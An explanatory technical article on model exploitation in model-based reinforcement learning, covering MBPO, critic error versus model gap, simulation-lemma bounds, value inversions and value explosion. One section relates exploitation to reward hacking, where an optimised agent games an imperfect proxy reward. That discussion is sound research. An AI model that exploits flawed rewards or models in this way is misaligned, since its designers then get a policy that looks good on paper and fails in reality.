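# Model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, and whether stable value estimates show robustness to it

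## How is a policy trained inside a learned model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward over time. Real trials are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, so model-based reinforcement learning moves most of them into a learned model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict how the environment would respond to an action.

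The network's predictions contain errors, and a policy trained on them can learn to score well by relying on those errors and then fail in the real environment, which researchers call model exploitation. They watch for it partly by tracking the training algorithm's running estimate of future reward. An estimate that climbs without limit shows that something has gone wrong, and many researchers are reassured when it settles at a sensible level. How much reassurance is justified depends on what the estimate measures, which depends on the details of the training loop.

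### States, rewards and values

For example, *Walker2D*, a test problem in the widely used Gymnasium library, simulates a flat, two-legged walking robot with seven body parts. Its **state** is a list of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and the velocities of all these parts. An **action** is a set of six torques, one for each joint. Every 0.008 seconds the robot receives a **reward** of one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso drops too low or tilts too far, or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds).

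A **policy**, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Its **return** is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The **discount factor** $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about a third of its face value. A walker that moves at three metres per second earns about 4 points a step, and if it never fell its return would be 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400. (Benchmark scores usually add up the rewards of an episode without discounting, which would give the same walker about 4,000, so one cannot hold a score directly against a value estimate.)

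The **Q-value** $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Nobody knows it in advance, so a second network, the **critic**, learns to estimate it. The critic learns from single transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state $s'$. For each transition the algorithm computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\phi}(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

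and nudges the critic's estimate at $(s,a)$ towards $y$. This is the one-step Bellman target. The bar on $\bar\phi$ marks a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

The target contains the critic's own estimate at the next state, and training on such a target is called **bootstrapping**. It lets the algorithm learn without waiting for an episode to finish. If the critic puts the walker's next state at 400, the target is 4 + 0.99 × 400 = 400, where only 4 points come from the data and the other 396 come from the critic's earlier estimate. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that repeating the exact update over a complete table of states and actions converges to the true Q-values. With neural networks and sampled data, that guarantee no longer holds, and an error at $s'$ can pass into the estimate at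 $s$.

Training in turn shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. Algorithms that alternate these two updates are called actor-critic methods. The most relevant one here is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. The formulas here omit that bonus.

### From Dyna to MBPO

SAC can train the walker on real transitions alone, but it needs a great many of them. A learned model can generate additional transitions. In this literature, the model usually consists of two predictors, one for the next state and one for the reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes them as $\widehat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and $\widehat{R}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$.

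The basic scheme, Dyna, dates from 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton applied the same learning rule to real experience and to hypothetical experience from a learned model. In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, a system that took 100 hypothetical steps for every real one generally found the best route by its fourth trip to the goal. Without hypothetical steps, the system learned only the last move before the goal on its first trip, and one more move on each further trip.

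*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) extends the scheme to continuous control with MBPO (model-based policy optimization). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes MBPO as Dyna with an ensemble of deep networks replacing the table and an actor-critic method replacing tabular Q-learning. On the walker, the loop runs as follows.

1. **Fit the model.** Seven networks train on all real transitions collected so far. Each outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward, and each trains on its own random resample of the data. (Statisticians call such resampling "bootstrapping" too, in an unrelated sense.)
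2. **Act.** The current policy takes a step in the real environment, and the transition joins the real data.
3. **Roll out.** The algorithm draws a recorded state at random. The policy picks an action there, and one of the seven networks, drawn afresh at each step, supplies the next state and the reward. This continues for $k$ steps. The algorithm generates 400 such rollouts for each real step.
4. **Update.** The critic moves towards its Bellman targets and the policy towards actions with higher estimates, 20 to 40 times for each real step.
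5. **Repeat** acting, rolling out and updating, and refit the model every 1,000 real steps.

Accounts differ slightly on which data step 4 uses. The pseudocode of Janner and colleagues updates the policy on model data alone, whereas Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe MBPO as sampling from both real and synthetic transitions. Either way, most or all of the data is synthetic. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found that synthetic transitions with biased predicted rewards could outweigh the few accurate real ones in the critic's training batches.

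The ensemble gives a rough measure of doubt as well. Where data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and elsewhere they may drift apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\hat f_m(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\right\|^2$$

MBPO does not subtract this quantity from the reward. Its main protection against model error is the shortness of the rollouts.

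Model errors compound over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. But longer rollouts also train the critic on states that the current policy would visit, whereas the stored data reflect older policies. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) describes this as a trade-off in which an intermediate rollout length is best. Janner and colleagues first derived a lower bound on the real return that was highest at a rollout length of $k = 0$, which would mean not using the model at all. When they replaced a worst-case assumption with measurements of how model error grows as the policy changes, the bound was highest at a length above zero, but only for a sufficiently accurate model.

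Their experiments also favoured short rollouts. On Hopper, a one-legged version of the walker, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 over training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On the walker, they kept $k$ at 1.

On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. But in earlier work that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil summarise, MBPO did no better than a randomly initialised policy on seven of fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a second benchmark that runs on the same physics engine. They traced the failures to how MBPO scales and defines its prediction targets, and after two fixes it beat SAC on five of the seven tasks. Later methods still commonly build on MBPO's loop, and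 many change only how they use the synthetic data.

Learned models have two other main uses. A planner can simulate candidate action sequences when choosing an action and pick the best one. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) does this, using a learned value estimate to account for the rewards after each simulated sequence ends. The Dreamer systems compress observations into an internal, or latent, state and train the policy entirely on imagined sequences of these states.

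### When new data can correct the model, and when they cannot

MBPO as described is an **online** method, since the policy keeps acting in the real environment. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the walker gains speed by throwing its torso forward. The policy learns to do that, and the walker falls in the real environment. The fall enters the data, and the next round of fitting can remove the mistake. Acting in the real environment can also correct over-optimistic critics. Levine and colleagues note that the policy attempts the transitions that look good, and the outcomes show that they are not.

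In **offline** reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on a fixed dataset, such as treatment records from a hospital or logs of someone else's robot, and acts in the environment only after training has finished. The training loop barely changes. In the pseudocode from *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the model trains once, rollouts start from states in the dataset, and a fixed ratio sets the share of real transitions in each batch. But the loop no longer includes step 2, which provided the correction. If the policy finds the forward lunge, training won't correct it unless the dataset happens to contain one.

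Levine and colleagues compare two ways of training a policy on a simpler problem, copying the correct action in every state. If the policy trains only on states someone else visited, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on those states, it may make on the order of $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes over an episode of $H$ steps, because one mistake takes it to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If it can also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound falls to the order of $H\epsilon$. For the walker, with 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, while the second allows about one in the whole episode. Offline reinforcement learning is harder than this problem because nobody supplies the correct actions.

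Online data can correct a model's errors but does not always do so. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must stand up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained MBPO's model on a stream of good experience with rewards well above zero. The model still predicted nearly all rewards to be close to zero, because errors in the next-state predictions outweighed errors in the reward during fitting. Rescaling the prediction targets helped, whereas more data of the same kind would not have.

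### Critic error and model gap

For any policy that comes out of this loop, one can ask how good it is in three ways. The **critic's estimate**, $\hat Q(\pi)$, is the critic's average Q-value over starting states and the actions the policy takes there. The **predicted return**, $\hat\eta(\pi)$, is what the policy would collect if the learned model were the environment. The **real return**, $\eta(\pi)$, is what it collects in the true environment. Provided all three use the same starting states, discount factor and reward terms,

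$$\underbrace{\hat Q(\pi) - \eta(\pi)}_{\text{total error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat Q(\pi) - \hat\eta(\pi)}_{\text{critic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi)}_{\text{model gap}}$$

Adding and subtracting the model's predicted return separates two failures that can produce the same overestimate. Suppose a walker earns 4 points a step and in reality falls after 47 steps, for a discounted return of about 150, but the critic estimates 400. If the model wrongly predicts endless walking, its predicted return is 400, so the critic has learned that return perfectly and the whole error of about 250 is model gap. If the model predicts the fall correctly, the same 250 is all critic error. The two errors can also cancel. If the model's predicted return is 400 but the critic estimates 150, the estimate happens to match the real return.

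Yu and colleagues give an exact expression for the model gap when the reward function is known:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat\rho^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \widehat T}\,V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the real return from state $s'$ onwards, $T$ is the true dynamics, and $\hat\rho^\pi$ is the discounted count of the policy's visits to each state and action inside the model. Each visit contributes the difference in $V^\pi$ between the next state the model predicts and the next state that would really follow. So an error in the angle of the walker's foot adds nothing to the gap if the robot walks on equally well from either position, while an error of the same size that turns a stumble into a step adds to it directly. The policy also determines which errors count, since only the states and actions it visits enter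 the sum. If the reward function is learned, its error over the same visits adds a further term.

A model's predicted return can be lower than the real return. The humanoid's reward predictor, for example, gave values near zero for states that earned more. Exploitation is the opposite case, where a policy gains predicted return from the model's mistakes. Janner and colleagues checked MBPO for exploitation by comparing predicted and real returns directly, without the critic.

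The identity holds arithmetically however training went, but it explains only loosely why the critic's estimate came out as it did. That explanation assumes the critic was trained to estimate the predicted return, which is only roughly true in MBPO.

The critic trains on model rollouts of $k$ steps that start from recorded states, not on whole episodes. Short rollouts can be enough, since a Bellman target needs only one transition, but the critic must also be trained at every state whose value is used in a target. Sims and colleagues point out that short rollouts break this condition at what they call edge-of-reach states, which rollouts can reach only at their last step. The critic's values at these states would be guesses even if the model were perfect.

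Mixing in real data moves the goal as well. Where real and synthetic transitions cover the same state and action, the critic settles on a weighted average of their targets, and so learns the value of a hybrid environment. The effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose the model predicts that a certain stride continues for ever, while in reality it ends in a fall at the very next step, and that one transition in ten is real. The predicted return is 400. The hybrid value is 4/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 37. A critic that fits its data perfectly then shows a critic error of −363, though the fault lies with the model. (Offline data will seldom contain the telling transition, so there the shift may be slight.)

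When the model is an ensemble, the predicted return is itself ambiguous. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes drawing a new network at each step, as MBPO does, from keeping one network for a whole episode. The two procedures generate different trajectories and, in general, different predicted returns, so anyone reporting a model gap has to state which procedure they used.

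For a related method, the error can be split in a way that allows for short rollouts. In *Model-Based Value Estimation for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018) studied value estimates that add $H$ steps of predicted reward to the critic's value at the last state. Under smoothness assumptions, they bounded the squared error by a model term plus a critic term, with the critic term multiplied by about $\gamma^{2H}$. They measured the critic against the real return, so their critic term differs from the critic error defined above. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, the multiplier is still 0.90, so the estimate depends largely on the critic. Halving the critic term would take a rollout of about 35 steps.

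## What counts as model exploitation?

Almost every learned model has a model gap for almost every policy. Researchers call the gap exploitation only when optimisation has caused it. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models with preference data, describes a policy that finds transitions the model misestimates and uses them to earn "artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment".

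Model exploitation starts with a mismatch of objectives. Fitting the model minimises its average prediction error, whereas the agent's objective, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, is to maximise reward. The average gives equal weight to errors that overestimate a policy's return and errors that underestimate it. Policy training, however, favours the behaviour with the highest predicted return, and a behaviour is more likely to be selected if the model overestimates its return.

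Suppose the walker can use many unusual strides. The model overestimates its speed by 0.5 metres per second after half of them and underestimates it by the same amount after the other half. The errors would cancel for a policy that mixed these strides at random, but a policy trained in the model learns to use only the overrated ones. This adds 0.5 points a step to its predicted reward, or 50 points to its predicted return at a discount factor of 0.99, which it would not earn in the real environment.

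A model can also be badly wrong without being exploitable. The humanoid's reward predictor predicted near-zero reward even for good behaviour, so the policy had little signal to learn from.

Compounding errors are also distinct from exploitation, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) treats them separately. Even a model with accurate single-step predictions can drift over a long plan. This happens even with a hand-written policy that was never optimised, and the drift can raise or lower the predicted return. Exploitation can happen without a long rollout. If the agent acts only once and the model overrates one of the available actions, optimisation will tend to pick that action. In practice the two problems make each other worse, since a long rollout gives a policy more time to reach states where the model is wrong.

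In ordinary machine learning, the problem most similar to model exploitation is overfitting. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) accept the comparison but argue that the usual remedies for overfitting are not enough. Testing a model on held-out data shows how well it predicts in situations like those in the data, while policy optimisation steers towards situations where data are scarce. They also tried stopping policy training early, based on the predicted return from held-out starting states. This helped only partly, because the same learned model made those predictions and tended to repeat its mistakes.

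### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Selection alone can produce a gap between estimated and actual value, even when the model doesn't tend to overrate anything. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when several options are compared, the one with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

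For example, suppose every policy in a set has a real return of 300, and the model's predicted returns scatter around 300 with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10. Averaged over all the policies, the model gap is zero. But the highest predicted return is on average about 308 among three policies, 315 among ten, 325 among a hundred and 332 among a thousand. The model is equally good in every case, and the gap comes from selecting the policy with the highest predicted return.

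The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulation results. Suppose the real returns of the hundred policies vary around 300, with a standard deviation of 20. The highest predicted return is then about 356. On average, a fifth of the excess over 300 is error, so that policy's real return is about 345. This is 11 points below the prediction, but the policy is still an excellent choice. Optimisation can therefore succeed even when the model gap is positive.

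Selecting the policy with the highest predicted return can do serious harm when prediction errors are much larger for some policies than for others. Suppose fifty familiar policies have a real return of 300 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1, while fifty unfamiliar ones have a real return of 250 and errors with a standard deviation of 30. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest predicted return is about 302 among the familiar policies and about 317 among the unfamiliar ones, so selecting the highest prediction usually lowers real return by 50 points. This example is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model tends to be accurate near its data and increasingly unreliable away from them.

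The sizes in these examples are not forecasts. Similar policies share many of the model's errors, so a thousand policies provide fewer than a thousand independent chances of an error in a policy's favour. On the other hand, policy training doesn't rely on chance to find such errors, since each update moves the policy towards whatever the current model and critic score more highly.

### How the term arose

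Researchers knew about this failure well before it was called model exploitation. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider used 50 recorded transitions to build a model of a simulated cart that had to move quickly to a new position without dropping the pole balanced on it. A planner that treated the model as exact produced a controller that moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed when it started further out, because the best path in the model strayed far from the data. A planner that used the same transitions but allowed for the model's uncertainty succeeded from 17 units away.

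*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) cites Schneider as an early user of "exploit" in the modern sense. This seems to be a misreading, because in Schneider's title the designer exploits uncertainty estimates to be careful. His cart-pole crash is a better precedent for the modern sense.

In the following decades the usual term was "model bias". *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used it for the assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough, and credited the point to Schneider and two other papers. The paper explained that many different functions fit a small dataset equally well. If a method picks one of them, its predictions away from the data are "essentially arbitrary", but the output doesn't show this. PILCO averages over the plausible functions instead, and it learned to swing up and balance a real pole from 17.5 seconds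 of experience. "Model bias" refers to a flaw in a method's assumptions, whether or not the policy exploits it.

Kurutach and colleagues attributed exploitation to the policy, which they wrote tends to "exploit regions where insufficient data is available". They also observed this on a simulated swimming robot, when they replaced their ensemble with a single model and tracked performance over repeated rounds of policy training. By the end of each round, predicted performance had risen while real performance had fallen. They computed the prediction by adding up rewards along simulated trajectories, without a critic, so the discrepancy was entirely model gap.

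*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described its learned model of a video game as "exploitable by the controller", even where the real game had no such loophole. A year later, Janner and colleagues used the phrase "model exploitation", and others adopted it. The related term "planner overfitting" describes a planner that finds spurious shortcuts in a learned model. Roboticists also speak of the "sim-to-real gap" when a controller developed in a simulator fails on the physical machine.

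### Exploitation as a large model gap

Most of these descriptions concern the size of the gap between predicted and actual performance. Janner and colleagues describe large discrepancies between predicted and true returns, and Levine and colleagues describe policies that perform substantially worse in reality than under the model. On this cardinal reading, a policy exploits its model if $\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi)$ is large and positive after optimisation.

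A classic result, the simulation lemma, limits how large the gap can get. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward function is known. Let $\delta$ be the model error, defined as the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) Then for every policy,

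$$|\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a model error of 0.01, the bound is 99, which is nearly useless because no policy can have a return above 100. At a model error of 0.02, the bound is 198 and rules out nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the standard proof is wasteful. It charges the model for misplacing a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, as if probability that had already gone astray could go astray again. They tracked the overlap instead. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability still lies on the same states in the model as in reality, so the two expected rewards at that step differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. Adding up the discounted differences gives

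$$|\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right] \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For the same numbers, the bound is now about 50, and at a model error of 0.02 it is about 66. Lobel and Parr proved that no tighter bound exists by constructing a case that meets it. In an example with two states, one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. In the model, an agent in the rewarding state stays there forever, for a return of 100. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to the other state, so its return is about 50, half of what the model predicts.

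The bound covers every policy, including one that training selected for its flattering errors. The price is that $\delta$ has to hold at every state and action. A network that predicts well on its training data offers no such guarantee elsewhere, and elsewhere is where exploitation tends to happen. Janner and colleagues therefore separated the model's error on the data-collecting policy's states, $\epsilon_m$, from the amount $\epsilon_\pi$ by which the policy has since changed. Their bound simplifies to

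$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat\eta(\pi) - \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m + 2\,\epsilon_\pi\big)$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A change in the policy adds about twice as much to the allowed shortfall as an equal model error. The formula shows what matters, but it guarantees very little. If the model error and the policy change are both 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, it allows a shortfall of 598 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 100.

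What an engineer presumably cares about is how much real return is lost by optimising in the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the model. Lobel and Parr split the loss as follows:

$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\eta(\pi^*) - \hat\eta(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of }\pi^*} + \underbrace{\hat\eta(\pi^*) - \hat\eta(\hat\pi)}_{\text{never positive}} + \underbrace{\hat\eta(\hat\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)}_{\text{model gap of }\hat\pi}$$

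The middle term cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound on the model gap.

The same equation shows why a large gap can be harmless. If the model adds 50 points to the return of every policy, the model gap of $\hat\pi$ is 50, but the model also overestimates the return of $\pi^*$ by 50, so the loss is zero. It would be odd to say that a policy had exploited this error, since every policy benefits from it equally.

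### Exploitation as a wrong ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose a definition that ignores such harmless offsets. They argue that designers use returns to compare policies, so a safe model is one that never reverses a comparison. Take the true dynamics $T$ and the learned dynamics $\widehat T$, with the same rewards, discount factor and starting states, and a set of policies $\Pi$. The two are **exploitable** on $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

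$$\eta(\pi) > \eta(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\eta(\pi') > \hat\eta(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi$ earns more than $\pi'$ in reality but less in the model. The ordinal reading defines exploitation as this kind of disagreement, called a value inversion.

Their main theorem is that inversions are nearly unavoidable. On any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, every pair of models is exploitable unless either model is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. A model is trivial on a set of policies if they all earn the same return in it, and two models are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order. Containing an open subset roughly means that, for some policy in the set, any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

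The proof compares two gradients at any given policy, one pointing in the direction in which the real return rises fastest and the other in the direction in which the predicted return does. Suppose only two action probabilities can vary, the real gradient is (1, 1) and the model's gradient is (1, 0). A small step in the direction (1, −2) then raises the predicted return by as much as it lowers the real return, so the policies before and after the step form a value inversion. The same construction works whenever the gradients point in different directions, even if the angle between them is small.

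The remaining possibility is that the gradients are aligned at every policy in the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that are aligned throughout the subset are aligned everywhere. The two models then rank all policies identically, a case the theorem already sets aside.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the optimum contains an open subset. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

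Neural-network policies are a less clear case because the theorem does not strictly apply to a network with fewer parameters than there are free action probabilities. Such a network can represent only a thin slice of all policies, which contains no open subset. But the gradient argument still applies. If the real and predicted returns have misaligned gradients with respect to the network's parameters, a small update can raise one and lower the other.

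#### The link to reward hacking

The definition copies one for **reward hacking**, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies ranks one way under the first and the other way under the second. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives equal reward to some options the owner values differently, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

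Skalse and colleagues had already proved the matching theorem for rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues could not simply reuse that proof, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Their theorem covers value inversions in general and includes the earlier result as a special case.

The two failures are closely related but not interchangeable. Given any exploitable pair of models, one can construct a hackable pair of rewards in the real environment by rewarding the agent for the states and actions that $\pi'$ visits more often than $\pi$. The converse does not hold. If an agent's reward depends only on which of two buttons it presses, a proxy that rewards the wrong button reverses the ranking of "always press the first" and "always press the second". No error in the dynamics could do that, because the dynamics have no effect on the reward here.

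When the model also predicts the reward, as MBPO's does, an inaccurate reward predictor is a hackable proxy in this vocabulary. Training in the model does not teach a policy to distinguish the reward predictor's errors from errors in the dynamics.

The parallel with proxy rewards doesn't hold for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a set always admits a proxy reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, yet never reverses the true ranking of two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a minor condition missing from that proof. They also show that models have no such guarantee, using three policies: one earns the reward at every step whatever the dynamics, one never earns it, and one falls in between. They conclude that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but this example doesn't support that, because every model ranks the three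 policies the same way and so no pair of models is exploitable on them. The example shows only that a finite set may have no model that ranks policies differently from reality without reversing any pair. If finitely many policies all have different real returns, a sufficiently accurate model will rank them all correctly.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theorem that matter more in practice. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas the walker's joint angles and torques are continuous. It also treats an inversion of a millionth of a point the same as a crash.

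### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To deal with tiny inversions, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are **$\varepsilon$-exploitable** if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set with

$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\eta(\pi') - \hat\eta(\pi) > \varepsilon$$

This version allows a positive guarantee, and the guarantee comes from the cardinal bound. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms by policy gives

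$$\big[\eta(\pi) - \hat\eta(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat\eta(\pi') - \eta(\pi')\big] > 2\varepsilon$$

Lobel and Parr's bound limits each bracket. If that limit is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the sum cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$, and no such pair of policies exists. Solving for the longest permissible planning horizon yields what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

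The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the formula gives $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. At the common discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, about nine times as long. For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so a horizon of 100 requires a model error of $1/99^2$, or about 0.0001, which is about a hundredth of the error in the 11-step example.

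The required model accuracy rises so steeply partly because the tolerance stays fixed at one point, which is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 steps but 1% at a horizon of 100. An engineer who accepts inversions of up to 9% at both horizons needs a model error of about 0.001 at the longer one, a tenfold improvement over the shorter.

The formula describes the worst case, and most pairs of models have smaller inversions than it allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared it with the actual inversions in small examples with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. One pair of models had a model error of 0.64 and a largest inversion of 4.35 points, against a bound of 8.52. Another had a higher model error, 0.81, but its largest inversion was only 0.66 points, against a bound of 8.79. A third pair ranked the policies identically, though the bound was still 5.58 points. Model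 error is therefore a poor predictor of how large the inversions between two models will be.

The guarantee is even less useful for a simulated robot. Total variation distance depends on how much probability the model puts on the right next state, but not on how close a wrong state is to the right one. In a deterministic simulator, predicting a joint angle that is off by a millionth of a degree makes the model error 1, the largest possible value. The safe horizon is then $1 + \varepsilon$, or two steps at a tolerance of 1. The MOPO paper's exact expression for the model gap avoids this problem because it compares returns rather than states.

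### Exploitable and exploited

For a given task and set of policies, a pair of models is either exploitable or not before any training happens, while "exploited" describes what a particular trained policy did. Skalse and colleagues make the same distinction for rewards, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". An exploitable pair may go unexploited if the inversion is among policies that training never reaches.

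The ordinal definition is also symmetric, so it counts excellent policies that the model underrates. Skalse and colleagues consider the equivalent case for rewards much less worrying, because an optimiser is unlikely to find a policy that scores badly on the measure it is optimising. They make an exception for simple behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Training may pass through these early, while both rewards are rising, and people may then trust the proxy before further optimisation makes things worse.

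To judge whether training exploited a model, one can compare the policy before training, $\pi_0$, with the policy after it, $\pi_1$:

$$\big[\hat\eta(\pi_1) - \hat\eta(\pi_0)\big] - \big[\eta(\pi_1) - \eta(\pi_0)\big]$$

This is the part of the predicted improvement that did not occur in the real return, and it equals the growth of the model gap over training. An error that adds the same amount to every policy's predicted return cancels out. Suppose the predicted return rises from 200 to 400. If the real return rises from 200 to 260, then 140 points of the predicted gain were spurious, though training still helped. If the real return instead falls from 200 to 150, the policies before and after training form a value inversion, and training has replaced the better policy with a worse one. Kurutach and colleagues saw this second pattern on the swimming robot. Measuring this requires the real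 return of both policies, which offline training does not provide.

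## Why do value estimates blow up, and is the model to blame?

The critic's estimates are available throughout training, and sometimes they are absurd. When Sims and colleagues ran the basic offline loop on recorded data from the walker, with no safeguard against model error, the estimates grew exponentially and passed $10^{10}$, compared with a return of 400 for the steady walker in the earlier examples.

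Bootstrapping can cause this kind of value explosion even when every prediction of the model is correct, but researchers usually blamed the model. They thought the policy had found states and actions for which the model wrongly predicted enormous rewards, and that the critic had simply learned from those predictions.

### How an error multiplies

The critic's target is a reward plus 0.99 times the critic's own value at the next state. Suppose training never updates the value at that next state. The critic still outputs a number there, since a neural network gives an output for any input, and the number shifts whenever training changes the network's weights. Say it moves $c$ times as far as the trained estimate does. If the trained estimate is too high by $e_n$, the untrained one is then too high by $c\,e_n$, and the next target passes this error back, discounted once:

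$$e_{n+1} = \gamma c\, e_n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_n = (\gamma c)^n\, e_0$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and $c = 1.00$, each update shrinks the error by 1%, and the estimate converges. With $c = 1.05$, the multiplier is 1.0395, and the error grows about 48-fold in 100 updates and about 2,300-fold in 200. The dividing line is $c = 1/\gamma$, or about 1.01, so it takes only slightly too much generalisation from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. (An update here replaces the estimate with its target in one go. Real training moves only part of the way each time, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it.)

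When the multiplier is below 1, the error settles, but not necessarily at zero. If $c$ is 0.9 and the untrained value has an extra error of 20 points, the trained estimate ends up about 182 points too high.

This recursion does not depend on the model's accuracy. Even if the reward and next state are exactly right in every transition, the error grows if $\gamma c$ exceeds 1. Errors in the model's rewards behave differently, because each update adds them to the estimate rather than multiplying them. With $c = 1$, a reward error of $\delta$ at every step raises the estimate by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. The overrated strides that added 0.5 points a step therefore raised the estimate by 50 points in total.

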